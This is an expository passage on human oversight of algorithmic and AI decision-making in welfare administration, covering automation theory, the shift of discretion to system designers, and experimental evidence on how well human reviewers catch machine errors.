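In Ashby's measure, a choice between signing and not signing contributes at most one bit per claim, and less when one answer is more common. An official who rejects one draft in forty contributes at most about 0.17 bits per draft, and one who approves every draft contributes nothing. A low figure does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the drafts may be right. To find out, the agency would have to compare a sample of approved drafts with the full files.

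### The ironies of automation

Control-room operators faced similar problems long before offices had language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. A designer may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the human role, but the designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble. The operator is also left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

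One of these tasks is to take over when the system fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. An operator also needs to understand the current state of the plant, and manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this. There is no time for that in an emergency, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

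The other task is monitoring. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

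Bainbridge considered it a more serious problem that the person monitoring the computer has what she called an impossible task. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can and use more factors. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the agency installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

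That conclusion applies best to a monitor who has the same information as the machine and less time. Joan's appeals officer did not need to recalculate the risk score, because a telephone call supplied a fact that the model lacked. Benefit decisions can also usually wait an hour, while a reactor fault may not. In other ways, monitoring is harder in the office than in the plant. A wrongful refusal sets off no alarm unless the claimant objects, and an official who has only ever approved drafts may never learn to work through a claim from the beginning.

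Some of Bainbridge's remedies are easy to apply to administration. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and officials could settle some claims without a computer's draft. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Training matters most where the automation works best, because operators there get the least practice. Bainbridge based these remedies on existing studies and industrial examples, and did not test them. Later sections cover experiments on how well reviewers detect a machine's mistakes.

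*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to training and procedures. It argues that specialists often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would succeed without it. An agency has to be more selective about which variation it allows, because it owes claimants equal treatment. Its handling of claims should vary with the facts, as Ashby's account of regulation requires, but not with which official opened the file, since that variation is arbitrary.

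### Levels of automation

In 1978 the American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, which became the standard way to describe how much a computer does. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Joan was working at level 5 when she refused. If the agency sent out every draft that nobody had stopped by the evening, it would move to level 6.

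However, a single level for a whole system does not show how automation varies between its functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the levels separately to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These resemble the Dutch control cycle, with the execution of the decision added. Joan's agency had automated the acquisition and analysis almost completely, and kept a person only for the decision. Another agency might also require approval but have its officials interview claimants and read their documents. Both would be at level 5 for the decision, but the second agency's officials would have far more information for deciding whether to approve.

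The paper's main reason for caution is that automation changes what people do instead of just replacing some of it. Designers should therefore choose levels of automation partly by their effects on workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. Critics doubt that the scheme can predict those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in real settings. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reports a more basic objection from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, namely that such lists wrongly assume technology can simply replace a person.

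### Can automation and human control both be high?

On the ten-level scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that trade-off and plots automation and human control on separate axes. A bicycle has high human control and little automation. An airbag has high automation and little human control, because nobody could react in time to control it. Shneiderman usually aims for designs that are high in both, such as a phone camera that sets the focus and exposure automatically, previews the picture and lets the user change the focus with a touch.

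A hospital pain pump is closer to an administrative system, because it limits what its user can do. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more medicine. Sensors and machine learning choose a suitable dose, the pump prevents an overdose and explains why, and staff at a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. Similarly, a benefits agency's system could show Joan the gap of 900 euros and ask her to explain it before any refusal, and an official could then read her reply. The agency would have more automation, and Joan and the official would both have more control.

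If the ten-level scale implies that more automation always means less human control, one counterexample refutes it, and the camera appears to be one. The claim still holds for a single decision at a single moment, because a system that acts without waiting for approval takes away the power to approve. Even then, the scale would fail as a design tool if moving up or down it did not predict how people perform, which is the weakness Jamieson and Skraaning point to.

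Shneiderman's view would fail for a particular task if people could not intervene in time or could not tell a good result from a bad one. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, making the traders' authority meaningless. Speed is less often the obstacle in a benefits office, where judging the result is harder. A photographer can see that the wrong face is in focus, but a well-written refusal does not show that the income was back pay.

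The view would also fail as a general theory if nobody could measure control independently of automation, because a vendor could then claim "high human control" for any system with an override button. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that objective measures do not exist yet, and lists loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant as unsolved problems. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which is sympathetic to Shneiderman, calls the framework "programmatic" and offers its own model as an account of the underlying process. An agency could test the view fairly directly by inserting known errors into two sets of equally automated drafts, giving one group of officials better information and more ways to intervene, and comparing how many errors each group corrects. The extra control would be nominal if the better-equipped group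 did no better.

### Socio-technical theory revised for AI

Most of these ideas predate systems that learn from data or produce outputs their designers cannot predict. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) argue that early socio-technical designers could arrange work around fixed technology and processes, whereas AI may change after installation and act more like a collaborator than a tool. They keep joint optimization but give priority to human needs, and extend it from individuals and organisations to the wider "ecosystem" of connected systems and to society. Under this framework, a benefits agency's design would also cover the tax authority's data, the model's supplier and the people who apply for benefits.

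A wider scope makes it harder to say who should do what. De Sitter and colleagues' objection to joint optimization also applies here, because adding levels does not explain how the parts fit together. Xu and Gao built the framework from a literature review and a comparison of AI with earlier technology. Their case study applies the framework to current practice in human-centred AI design, rather than testing it in a workplace, and produces a second framework.

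Herrmann (2024) takes a more practical approach in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, revising eight existing socio-technical heuristics, or rules of thumb, in light of 18 papers on human-centred AI. Under the revised heuristic on visibility, for instance, people should be able to explore how an AI system behaves and find out what data it was trained on. He adds that software need not provide all of the explanation. A user who cannot understand an output should be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the field.

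Herrmann also prefers temporary, limited interventions to a complete stop, which can be risky if some of the people involved do not know about it. For example, an official might hold all refusals based on a single month's earnings while other claims went ahead. He notes that oversight takes effort and can cause stress, so an agency that asks its officials to exercise control has to allow time for it in their workload.

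Herrmann's heuristic on flexibility would let people choose between AI systems, decide when to use them and work with as few strict rules as possible. Like minimal critical specification, it is hard to reconcile with equal treatment in a public agency. Herrmann recognises that socio-technical methods give too little weight to fairness to people outside the system, and he suggests a further heuristic on values may be needed.

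The original eight heuristics have some empirical support. Herrmann and his colleagues compared a draft set of categories with 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as health care, manufacturing and education, and adjusted the set where problems did not fit. This showed that the categories could describe what goes wrong, but not that organisations which follow the heuristics have fewer problems. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, and Herrmann reports no test of the revised versions.

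## Setting the rules: discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers

By the time a draft refusal of Joan Pruitt's claim reached an official, other people had made most of the choices that produced it, including the single-month check and the risk threshold. In older agencies, the officials who met claimants made many such choices themselves, case by case.

### Officials as policy makers

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave the standard account of how public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, use their substantial discretion. Legislators and senior managers set the main terms of a policy, such as benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but a police officer, for example, decides whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Lipsky argued that such decisions, together with the routines officials invent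 to cope with too much work, in effect become public policy.

More rules do not necessarily reduce this discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States were so long, and changed so often, that officials could only apply them selectively. The Boston Housing Authority tried to remove discretion in 1968 with a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. The rule required staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many staff wanted to keep favouring elderly white applicants, so they told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and acted on their files while other people's stayed lost, and the integration plan failed.

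Lipsky thought that officials at their worst gave in to favouritism and stereotyping, but he expected discretion to survive. Teaching, policing and judging involve situations too complicated to reduce to a programme, and the public wants compassion as well as impartiality. He wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. In some large agencies, though, computers had been taking over parts of this decision-making since the 1960s.

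### From the counter to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced that change in the Netherlands and distinguished three kinds of agency.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
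| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in single cases | Ample | Little | None |

Student grants passed through all three stages. At first, officials decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. Many knew their students and telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. One department head saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that the student did not need a grant. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a detailed new statute in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. Later, students entered the data themselves, which left the clerks with little to do.

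Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate, a central agency sends out a fixed fine, and an official looks at the case only if the driver appeals. A driver who proved that a road sign had been missing might have paid less before the change, but the law no longer allowed that reduction afterwards.

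In both cases the legislature rewrote the law at about the time the agency automated, so the computer alone did not remove the officials' discretion. Bovens and Zouridis think the two changes reinforce each other. Software is easier to write for a law in "if/then" form than for one that tells officials to weigh several interests, and an agency with software wants more "if/then" laws. They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing.

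Their main point is that some discretion survived but passed to different people. Somebody still had to decide what a vague legal term meant before a program could apply it. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, chose one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and the computer applied it to everyone until an administrative court rejected it. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, and that the danger lies in how automation changes relations among the people around it. Automation may leave nobody to exercise the discretion that the legislature expected.

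### Linked systems and new experts

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the subject after nearly two decades and found that agencies had linked their systems into chains. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014. The result goes to another agency that pays a means-tested supplement. A computer also decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and other agencies use the resulting income figure for their own decisions. A designer at the tax authority can therefore affect someone's benefits without working on benefits. Mistakes also pass from one agency to the next and are hard to remove. In some systems, staff could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn; they could only attach a note that it was wrong.

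Software developers and data analysts had gained influence. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers worked in a separate building and proposed changes to the system. They had no formal power to decide, but in practice they steered much of the system's development. Data analysts looked for patterns that might indicate fraud, and so helped determine which citizens an official would investigate. Even officials who kept their discretion used it only on the cases that the system sent them.

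Zouridis and colleagues note that formal authority had not moved, because a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application. But a manager who approves a proposal without understanding the code is in much the same position as Joan's official, who signed a summary without seeing the payslips.

Discretion also did not move entirely to designers. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation, though the computer system hid it. Staff who enter the facts can still choose how to describe them. Officials lose even that choice when citizens fill in the forms themselves or another agency supplies the data.

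*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes the overall effect as centralisation, because a few designers and analysts now have discretion that many officials used to share. A designer's mistake can affect every claimant in the country, many more people than a prejudiced caseworker harms on one caseload.

### How a design choice becomes a decision about a person

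System designers in effect decide claims, though they seldom think of themselves as doing so. Five of the choices behind a refusal like Joan's show how they do this.

Somebody had to define the data field "monthly income", and more than one definition is reasonable. Joan's agency counts wages in the month when the employer pays them, so her back pay took her over the limit for March. If the agency counted wages in the month when the employee earned them, she would have stayed under the limit.

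Designers choose a target variable, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The agency wants to find claimants who conceal income, but its old files record only what officials did about them. An analyst might therefore train the model to predict refusals. The model would then also learn from wrongful refusals. If Joan had not appealed, her file would have counted as a successfully detected false claim. Using only cases in which a full investigation confirmed concealment would give the model fewer but better examples.

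*Setting a threshold.* Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 conceal income, and fully investigates every claim that scores above a chosen number. Suppose also that 2,000 of the claimants work irregular hours, like Joan, and that their uneven earnings tend to raise their scores. With the same model and the same claimants, three thresholds might give these results:

| Investigate scores above | Claims investigated | False claims found | Correct claims investigated | Irregular-hours claimants investigated | Other claimants investigated |
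|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 250 of 8,000 (3.1%) |
| 70 | 1,000 | 320 | 680 | 500 of 2,000 (25%) | 500 of 8,000 (6.3%) |
| 60 | 2,000 | 420 | 1,580 | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 8,000 (12.5%) |

Joan, who scored 71, would be investigated at a threshold of 60 or 70, but not at 80. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 finds another 100 false claims but also means investigating another 900 people whose claims are correct. At 60, half of all claimants with irregular hours are investigated, compared with an eighth of the others. Statistics cannot determine whether this trade-off is worthwhile. The manager who set the threshold at 60 made that decision, perhaps considering only how many investigators were available.

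A prompt is the written instruction given to a language model. "Draft a refusal if the tax record exceeds the declared income" would produce Joan's letter. "If the figures differ, draft a letter asking the claimant to explain" would probably have revealed the back pay before anyone refused her. The second instruction gives claimants something like a right to be heard, and an employee could add or delete it in a minute.

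An agency that buys a finished system also accepts the choices the supplier made in designing it. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may then rely on a supplier's general test results instead of testing the product on their own work. They give the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models and was meant to guide business owners through local regulations. It wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The contract may also determine whether the agency can inspect the model, change a threshold or refuse an update.

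### Who can state the rule, and who can change it

The Dutch studies concerned programs that people had written line by line. Whether their conclusions hold for newer systems depends partly on how each type of system gets its rules. Rystrøm and colleagues sort systems into five classes, separating two systems only if the technical difference between them affects a public value such as transparency, non-discrimination or accountability. The table below applies these classes to the question of authority.

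| System | Who can state the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers who can read the code | Programmers, with a manager's approval |
| Glass-box model | Analysts can read what the model learned, though nobody wrote it | Analysts, by retraining; managers, by moving the threshold |
| Black-box model | Nobody exactly; testers can describe how it behaves | The same people, with less idea of what else will change |
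| General-purpose model | Staff can quote the prompt, but nobody can state exactly how the model applies it | The agency controls the prompt; usually only the supplier can change the model |
| Agent | Staff can state the goal and the permissions, but not the steps in advance | Whoever sets the goal, tools and permissions; the supplier, for the underlying model |

Hand-coded rules are less transparent in practice than the first row suggests. In both of the later Dutch cases, Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, because staff had been adding to the programs for years. Even a readable rule may have effects that nobody noticed. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could discriminate against women on maternity leave without mentioning sex.

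When a model is trained, people choose the data and the target, and the training produces the rule. Amazon's experimental recruitment model learned from ten years of CVs to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges. No one had written that rule, and an auditor could not have found it in any single line of the program. General-purpose models can produce a fluent explanation of a decision on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the explanation may not reflect what led to the output.

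Designers decide the least in advance when they use an agent, but they can still set some very firm limits on it. If Joan's agency gave an agent no access to outgoing mail, the agent could not send a refusal that way, however it interpreted its goal. This restriction is a hand-coded rule that staff can state and change. Agencies can therefore combine the classes, and a simple written rule may be the best way to limit a model that nobody fully understands.

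Rystrøm and colleagues found that researchers often overlook such distinctions. They started with 109 of the most-cited papers from leading journals in the field, published between 2019 and 2025, and kept the 91 that treated AI as a subject. A language model extracted the main claims, and human coders then read each paper and classified them. The coders could not tell what kind of system 50 of the papers (55%) were about. In 31%, the introduction raised concerns about one kind of system, but the study examined another. Eleven papers studied general-purpose models, and none studied agents.

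These rates may be too low, since the second coder could remove criticisms but not add them, and removed 20 of 148. But the second coder knew what the first had decided, and the researchers did not measure how often two coders working independently would agree. Selecting papers by citations also favors older research, which may be why agents are missing. The results are still a good reason to be cautious about any general claim that "AI" moves discretion to designers. The best evidence for that claim comes from hand-coded systems in one country.

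### How agencies reorganise

Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025), in *AI-augmented government transformation*, interviewed 14 people who had introduced AI into European public administrations, mostly as IT managers. The work of setting and maintaining rules fell to data scientists, auditors and language specialists in newly created jobs, and to existing staff who were given new tasks. Some officials labelled data by hand so that a model could learn from it. An official who labels an old case "suspicious" exercises a kind of discretion over future claimants, although the task may look clerical.

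Work on a system continued after it went into use. One manager's organisation had to train its chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it performed satisfactorily. The same manager had 30 people looking after 14 AI applications, and they spent 65% of their time on maintenance and improvement. Another interviewee described annual reviews that compared a system's outputs with the previous year's and assessed the legal and ethical risks. An agency that sets its rules "in advance" may therefore keep revising them for as long as it uses the system, and a legislature that examined the first version would know little about later versions.

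Several interviewees also relied on universities and companies for expertise, and one wanted a "good mix" of outsourcing and in-house development. Tangi and colleagues acknowledge that they treated AI as a single technology, and did not measure whether reorganising improved services. The interviews include neither front-line officials nor citizens, and are better evidence of what project managers consider necessary than of what works.

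*Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap* (Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixteen interviews at different levels of one public organisation in Kenya. Employees had started using generative AI on their own initiative, and this "shadow AI" was widespread before formal controls caught up. Managers responded gradually, with closer human oversight and informal guidance. The study found that accountability stayed firmly with people.

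This partly reverses the Dutch pattern. An official who writes a private prompt for drafting letters regains some of the discretion that earlier software took away, and neither managers nor citizens can see how it is used. Evidence from one organisation cannot show how common this is. Interviews are also a limited test of accountability, because it is easier to learn from them whom staff regard as accountable than whether anyone would have to answer for a serious mistake.

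### Do people keep authority by setting the rules?

A defender of automation could still argue that human judgement governs every case, because people chose the rules the machine applies. This view is most appealing when automation is compared with the practices it would replace. No program would cut a student's grant because the applicant had come by car, unless someone had written that rule where others might find it. Zouridis and colleagues think automation has in many respects made large agencies fairer as well as faster, because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who receives a benefit.

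Caseworkers' use of discretion today can also vary with the calendar. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) examined data from a homelessness service where caseworkers could override the official policy on whom to prioritise, and found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Some people may therefore have gained or lost an exception because of the date, although the finding is only descriptive and Monday's clients may have differed from Friday's. The paper also models discretion as something officials have to ration over time, so using more of it early need not mean that they were careless.

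Written rules can also make policy visible. A city council can debate whether the threshold should be 60 or 70, but it could not have debated which files a clerk in Boston would lose. This kind of debate requires agencies to publish their rules, and many do not. Mark and Morison's *Governing AI Decision-Making* (2025) reports that only 5% of the AI systems identified in the Dutch government appear in the government's public register. France's family-benefits agency at first refused to release the code of its scoring system, saying this would help fraudsters. That worry is reasonable for some details of fraud detection, but secrecy also prevents the public from judging the policy behind the score. A visible rule can still be wrong, and a bad rule applies to everyone it covers, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

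The view is weakest on who "people" are. Voters choose a legislature, and the legislature sets an income limit, but nobody elected the contractor who decided to check a single month's income. A minister's formal approval gives that decision a mandate only if the minister knew there was a choice to make. With a trained model, there may be no rule for anyone to approve. People can still choose the model's target, test its results and set its threshold. These powers give them real authority over the system's general behaviour, but not over the reason for each decision.

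Rules made in advance also cannot cover every case. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls encoded discretion asymmetric because an official can soften a rule for one person, but softening it in the software means redesigning the system. Joan's back pay needed an exception that week, while a redesign might have helped the next claimant in her position some months later.

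Bovens and Zouridis proposed remedies for several of these problems. Parliament would review how an agency translates a law into software, and citizens could read the decision trees online. A hardship clause would let people raise circumstances that the program ignores, and a charter could guarantee that a member of staff would look at their case on request. The first two proposals assume a readable rule. For a model like the one that scored Joan, a parliamentary committee would instead have to ask what the model learned to predict, who chose the threshold, and how many correct claims the model sends for investigation in each group of claimants.

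## Reviewing single cases: what human reviewers catch and miss

The people who write an agency's rules cannot foresee every claim, so many agencies have someone check each machine-made draft before it goes out. The official who reviewed Joan Pruitt's case missed an error that one telephone call would have revealed. Reviewers can also overturn a correct draft. Whether review helps depends on how often they make each mistake.

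### What reaches the reviewer

The official had a summary of the claim, a risk score of 71 and a draft letter. A proper check would have meant opening the payslips, comparing them with several months of tax records and perhaps telephoning the school. If the official had three hours that day to review forty drafts, each would get four and a half minutes. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, the official could properly check only nine of the forty.

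The official also needs some reason to suspect a particular draft. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how such reasons disappear through *qualification attrition*. As an analysis passes from one person or system to the next, its assumptions and doubts may weaken or drop out before anyone authorises the result. For example, the contractor might write in the manual that the matching program checks only a single month. The program then reports a gap of 900 euros, which the language model describes as undeclared income. The official reads this as an established fact, though each step may look competent by itself.

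Shortening a document need not cause this loss if the summary keeps the one caveat that matters, and reviewers can also miss that caveat in a long report. A more explainable risk model would not prevent the loss if the warning disappears later in the process. Hill developed the theory from existing literature and did not test it, so it provides no estimate of how often reviewers lose a decisive caveat. But it does suggest a line that Joan's agency could easily add to the summary: "Only March checked. Late wages can look like a gap."

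### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Joan's official |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that changes the outcome | Could stop the letter |
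| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and the possible remedies | Had not seen the payslips, and may not have known that the program checked one month |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Doubtful by the fortieth draft |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent wrong decisions, with due regard for other interests | Probably present, though a target for files cleared would work against it |

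A reviewer's causal power over a system has to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as a real one. Having no real choice may also affect how reviewers see their own position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

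Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Fitting intentions are needed because a racist who oversees university admissions may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

The definition doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because that varies with the setting. An agency therefore cannot use it to decide whether four and a half minutes per draft is enough. The definition is more useful for explaining why a review failed. In Joan's case, it points to the missing payslips as the reason, rather than to the official's lack of power.

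Several of the conditions depend on the reviewer's job as much as on the software. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders despite good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a role that people find meaningful. The Tavistock researchers had similar objections to giving each miner a single task. An agency that has its caseworkers approve drafts full-time is moving towards the kind of job the researchers criticised.

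### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can correct many errors and still increase the total number. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of the errors, or 120, leaving 280. They also overturn some of the 9,600 correct decisions, and if they overturn more than 120 of these, the agency ends up with more than the original 400 errors.

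| | No review | Reviewers overturn 1% of correct decisions | Reviewers overturn 2% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original errors left | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| New errors | 0 | 96 | 192 |
| Total errors | 400 | 376 | 472 |

With the higher rate of mistaken overrides, the agency would have made fewer errors with no review at all. The break-even rate is the one at which new errors exactly cancel the 120 corrections:

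120 ÷ 9,600 = 0.0125, or 1.25%

More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*f* < *d* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

This makes review harder to justify as the machine improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, the break-even rate falls to about 0.3%. Reviewers who correct 30% of errors and overturn 1% of correct decisions reduced the number of errors when the machine was less accurate, but now they would remove 30 errors and add 99, raising the total from 100 to 169.

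When every decision is a yes or no, the condition is that more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, 120 of 216 overrides are right at the lower rate, but only 120 of 312 at the higher one.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may have good reason to weigh them differently. If the 10,000 decisions are all draft refusals, a reviewer's correction prevents a wrongful refusal and a mistaken override causes a wrongful payment. If a legislature considered a wrongful refusal three times as serious as a wrongful payment, the break-even rate would triple to 3.75%, and reviewers who overturned 2% of correct refusals would do more good than harm.

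### Deference, distrust and selective adherence

Research on automation bias began with settings such as aviation and equipment monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of the bias in these settings, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. In a benefits office, an official might miss a false claim because the risk score was low, or approve a refusal like Joan's because the score was high. There is also evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses, although its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

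Experiments on public decisions have found less automation bias than this history would suggest. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, found the same and also compared teachers of different ethnic backgrounds. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority.

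Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*: people follow advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and it remains unclear how far the second study's finding applies to professionals.

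Police officers in the Netherlands also judged advice by what they already believed. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, recruited 124 officers in 2021 and showed them up to three fictional incidents, such as the robbery of a cash machine. A mock AI system recommended intercepting the suspects either at a place where officers would normally expect them to go or at one where they would not. The system explained only some of its recommendations, each in a sentence.

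Across 294 responses, officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale. Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias may be a greater risk in front-line work than automation bias. Officers could correct a machine's error that conflicted with their experience, but probably not one that matched their prejudices.

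The incidents had no verified right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the officers' scepticism improved their decisions. The officers were also using a mock system for the first time. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly appears where people have long worked with reliable systems. An official who has seen a thousand sound drafts may be less sceptical of the next one than these officers were of the mock system.

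The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what overseers do when a system discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the design in more detail. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well in an earlier task. One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

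Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women and Germans. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italians. The researchers had warned the group using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the warning alone did not make them effective overseers.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as distrust of algorithms rather than automation bias. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. They followed the generic model often enough to adopt its discrimination, but not often enough to benefit from its predictions. They were also no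 more willing to follow the fair model than the generic one.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair, and they wanted better guidance on when to override. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first is a problem of fitting intentions and the second is a problem of epistemic access.

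*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that both members of the American public and cadets at the West Point military academy erred more often by rejecting correct advice than by following incorrect advice. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The cadets' training or experience may have protected them against automation bias, but it apparently did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The two groups also differed in many ways besides training, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

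Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that officials do whatever a computer recommends, but they do not show that review works. An official who accepts or rejects advice depending on whether it fits a stereotype is using independent judgement, but not in a way that helps claimants.

### Does adding a person improve on the machine?

The Dutch experiments measured trust and adherence. Testing whether review makes decisions more accurate requires comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

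People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when approving or rejecting a case.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study in the analysis show this pattern.

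| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. People who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, for example, have little basis for overruling a program that can. A human had the final say in over 95% of the systems they analysed, so the findings are directly relevant to agencies that require a human to make the final decision.

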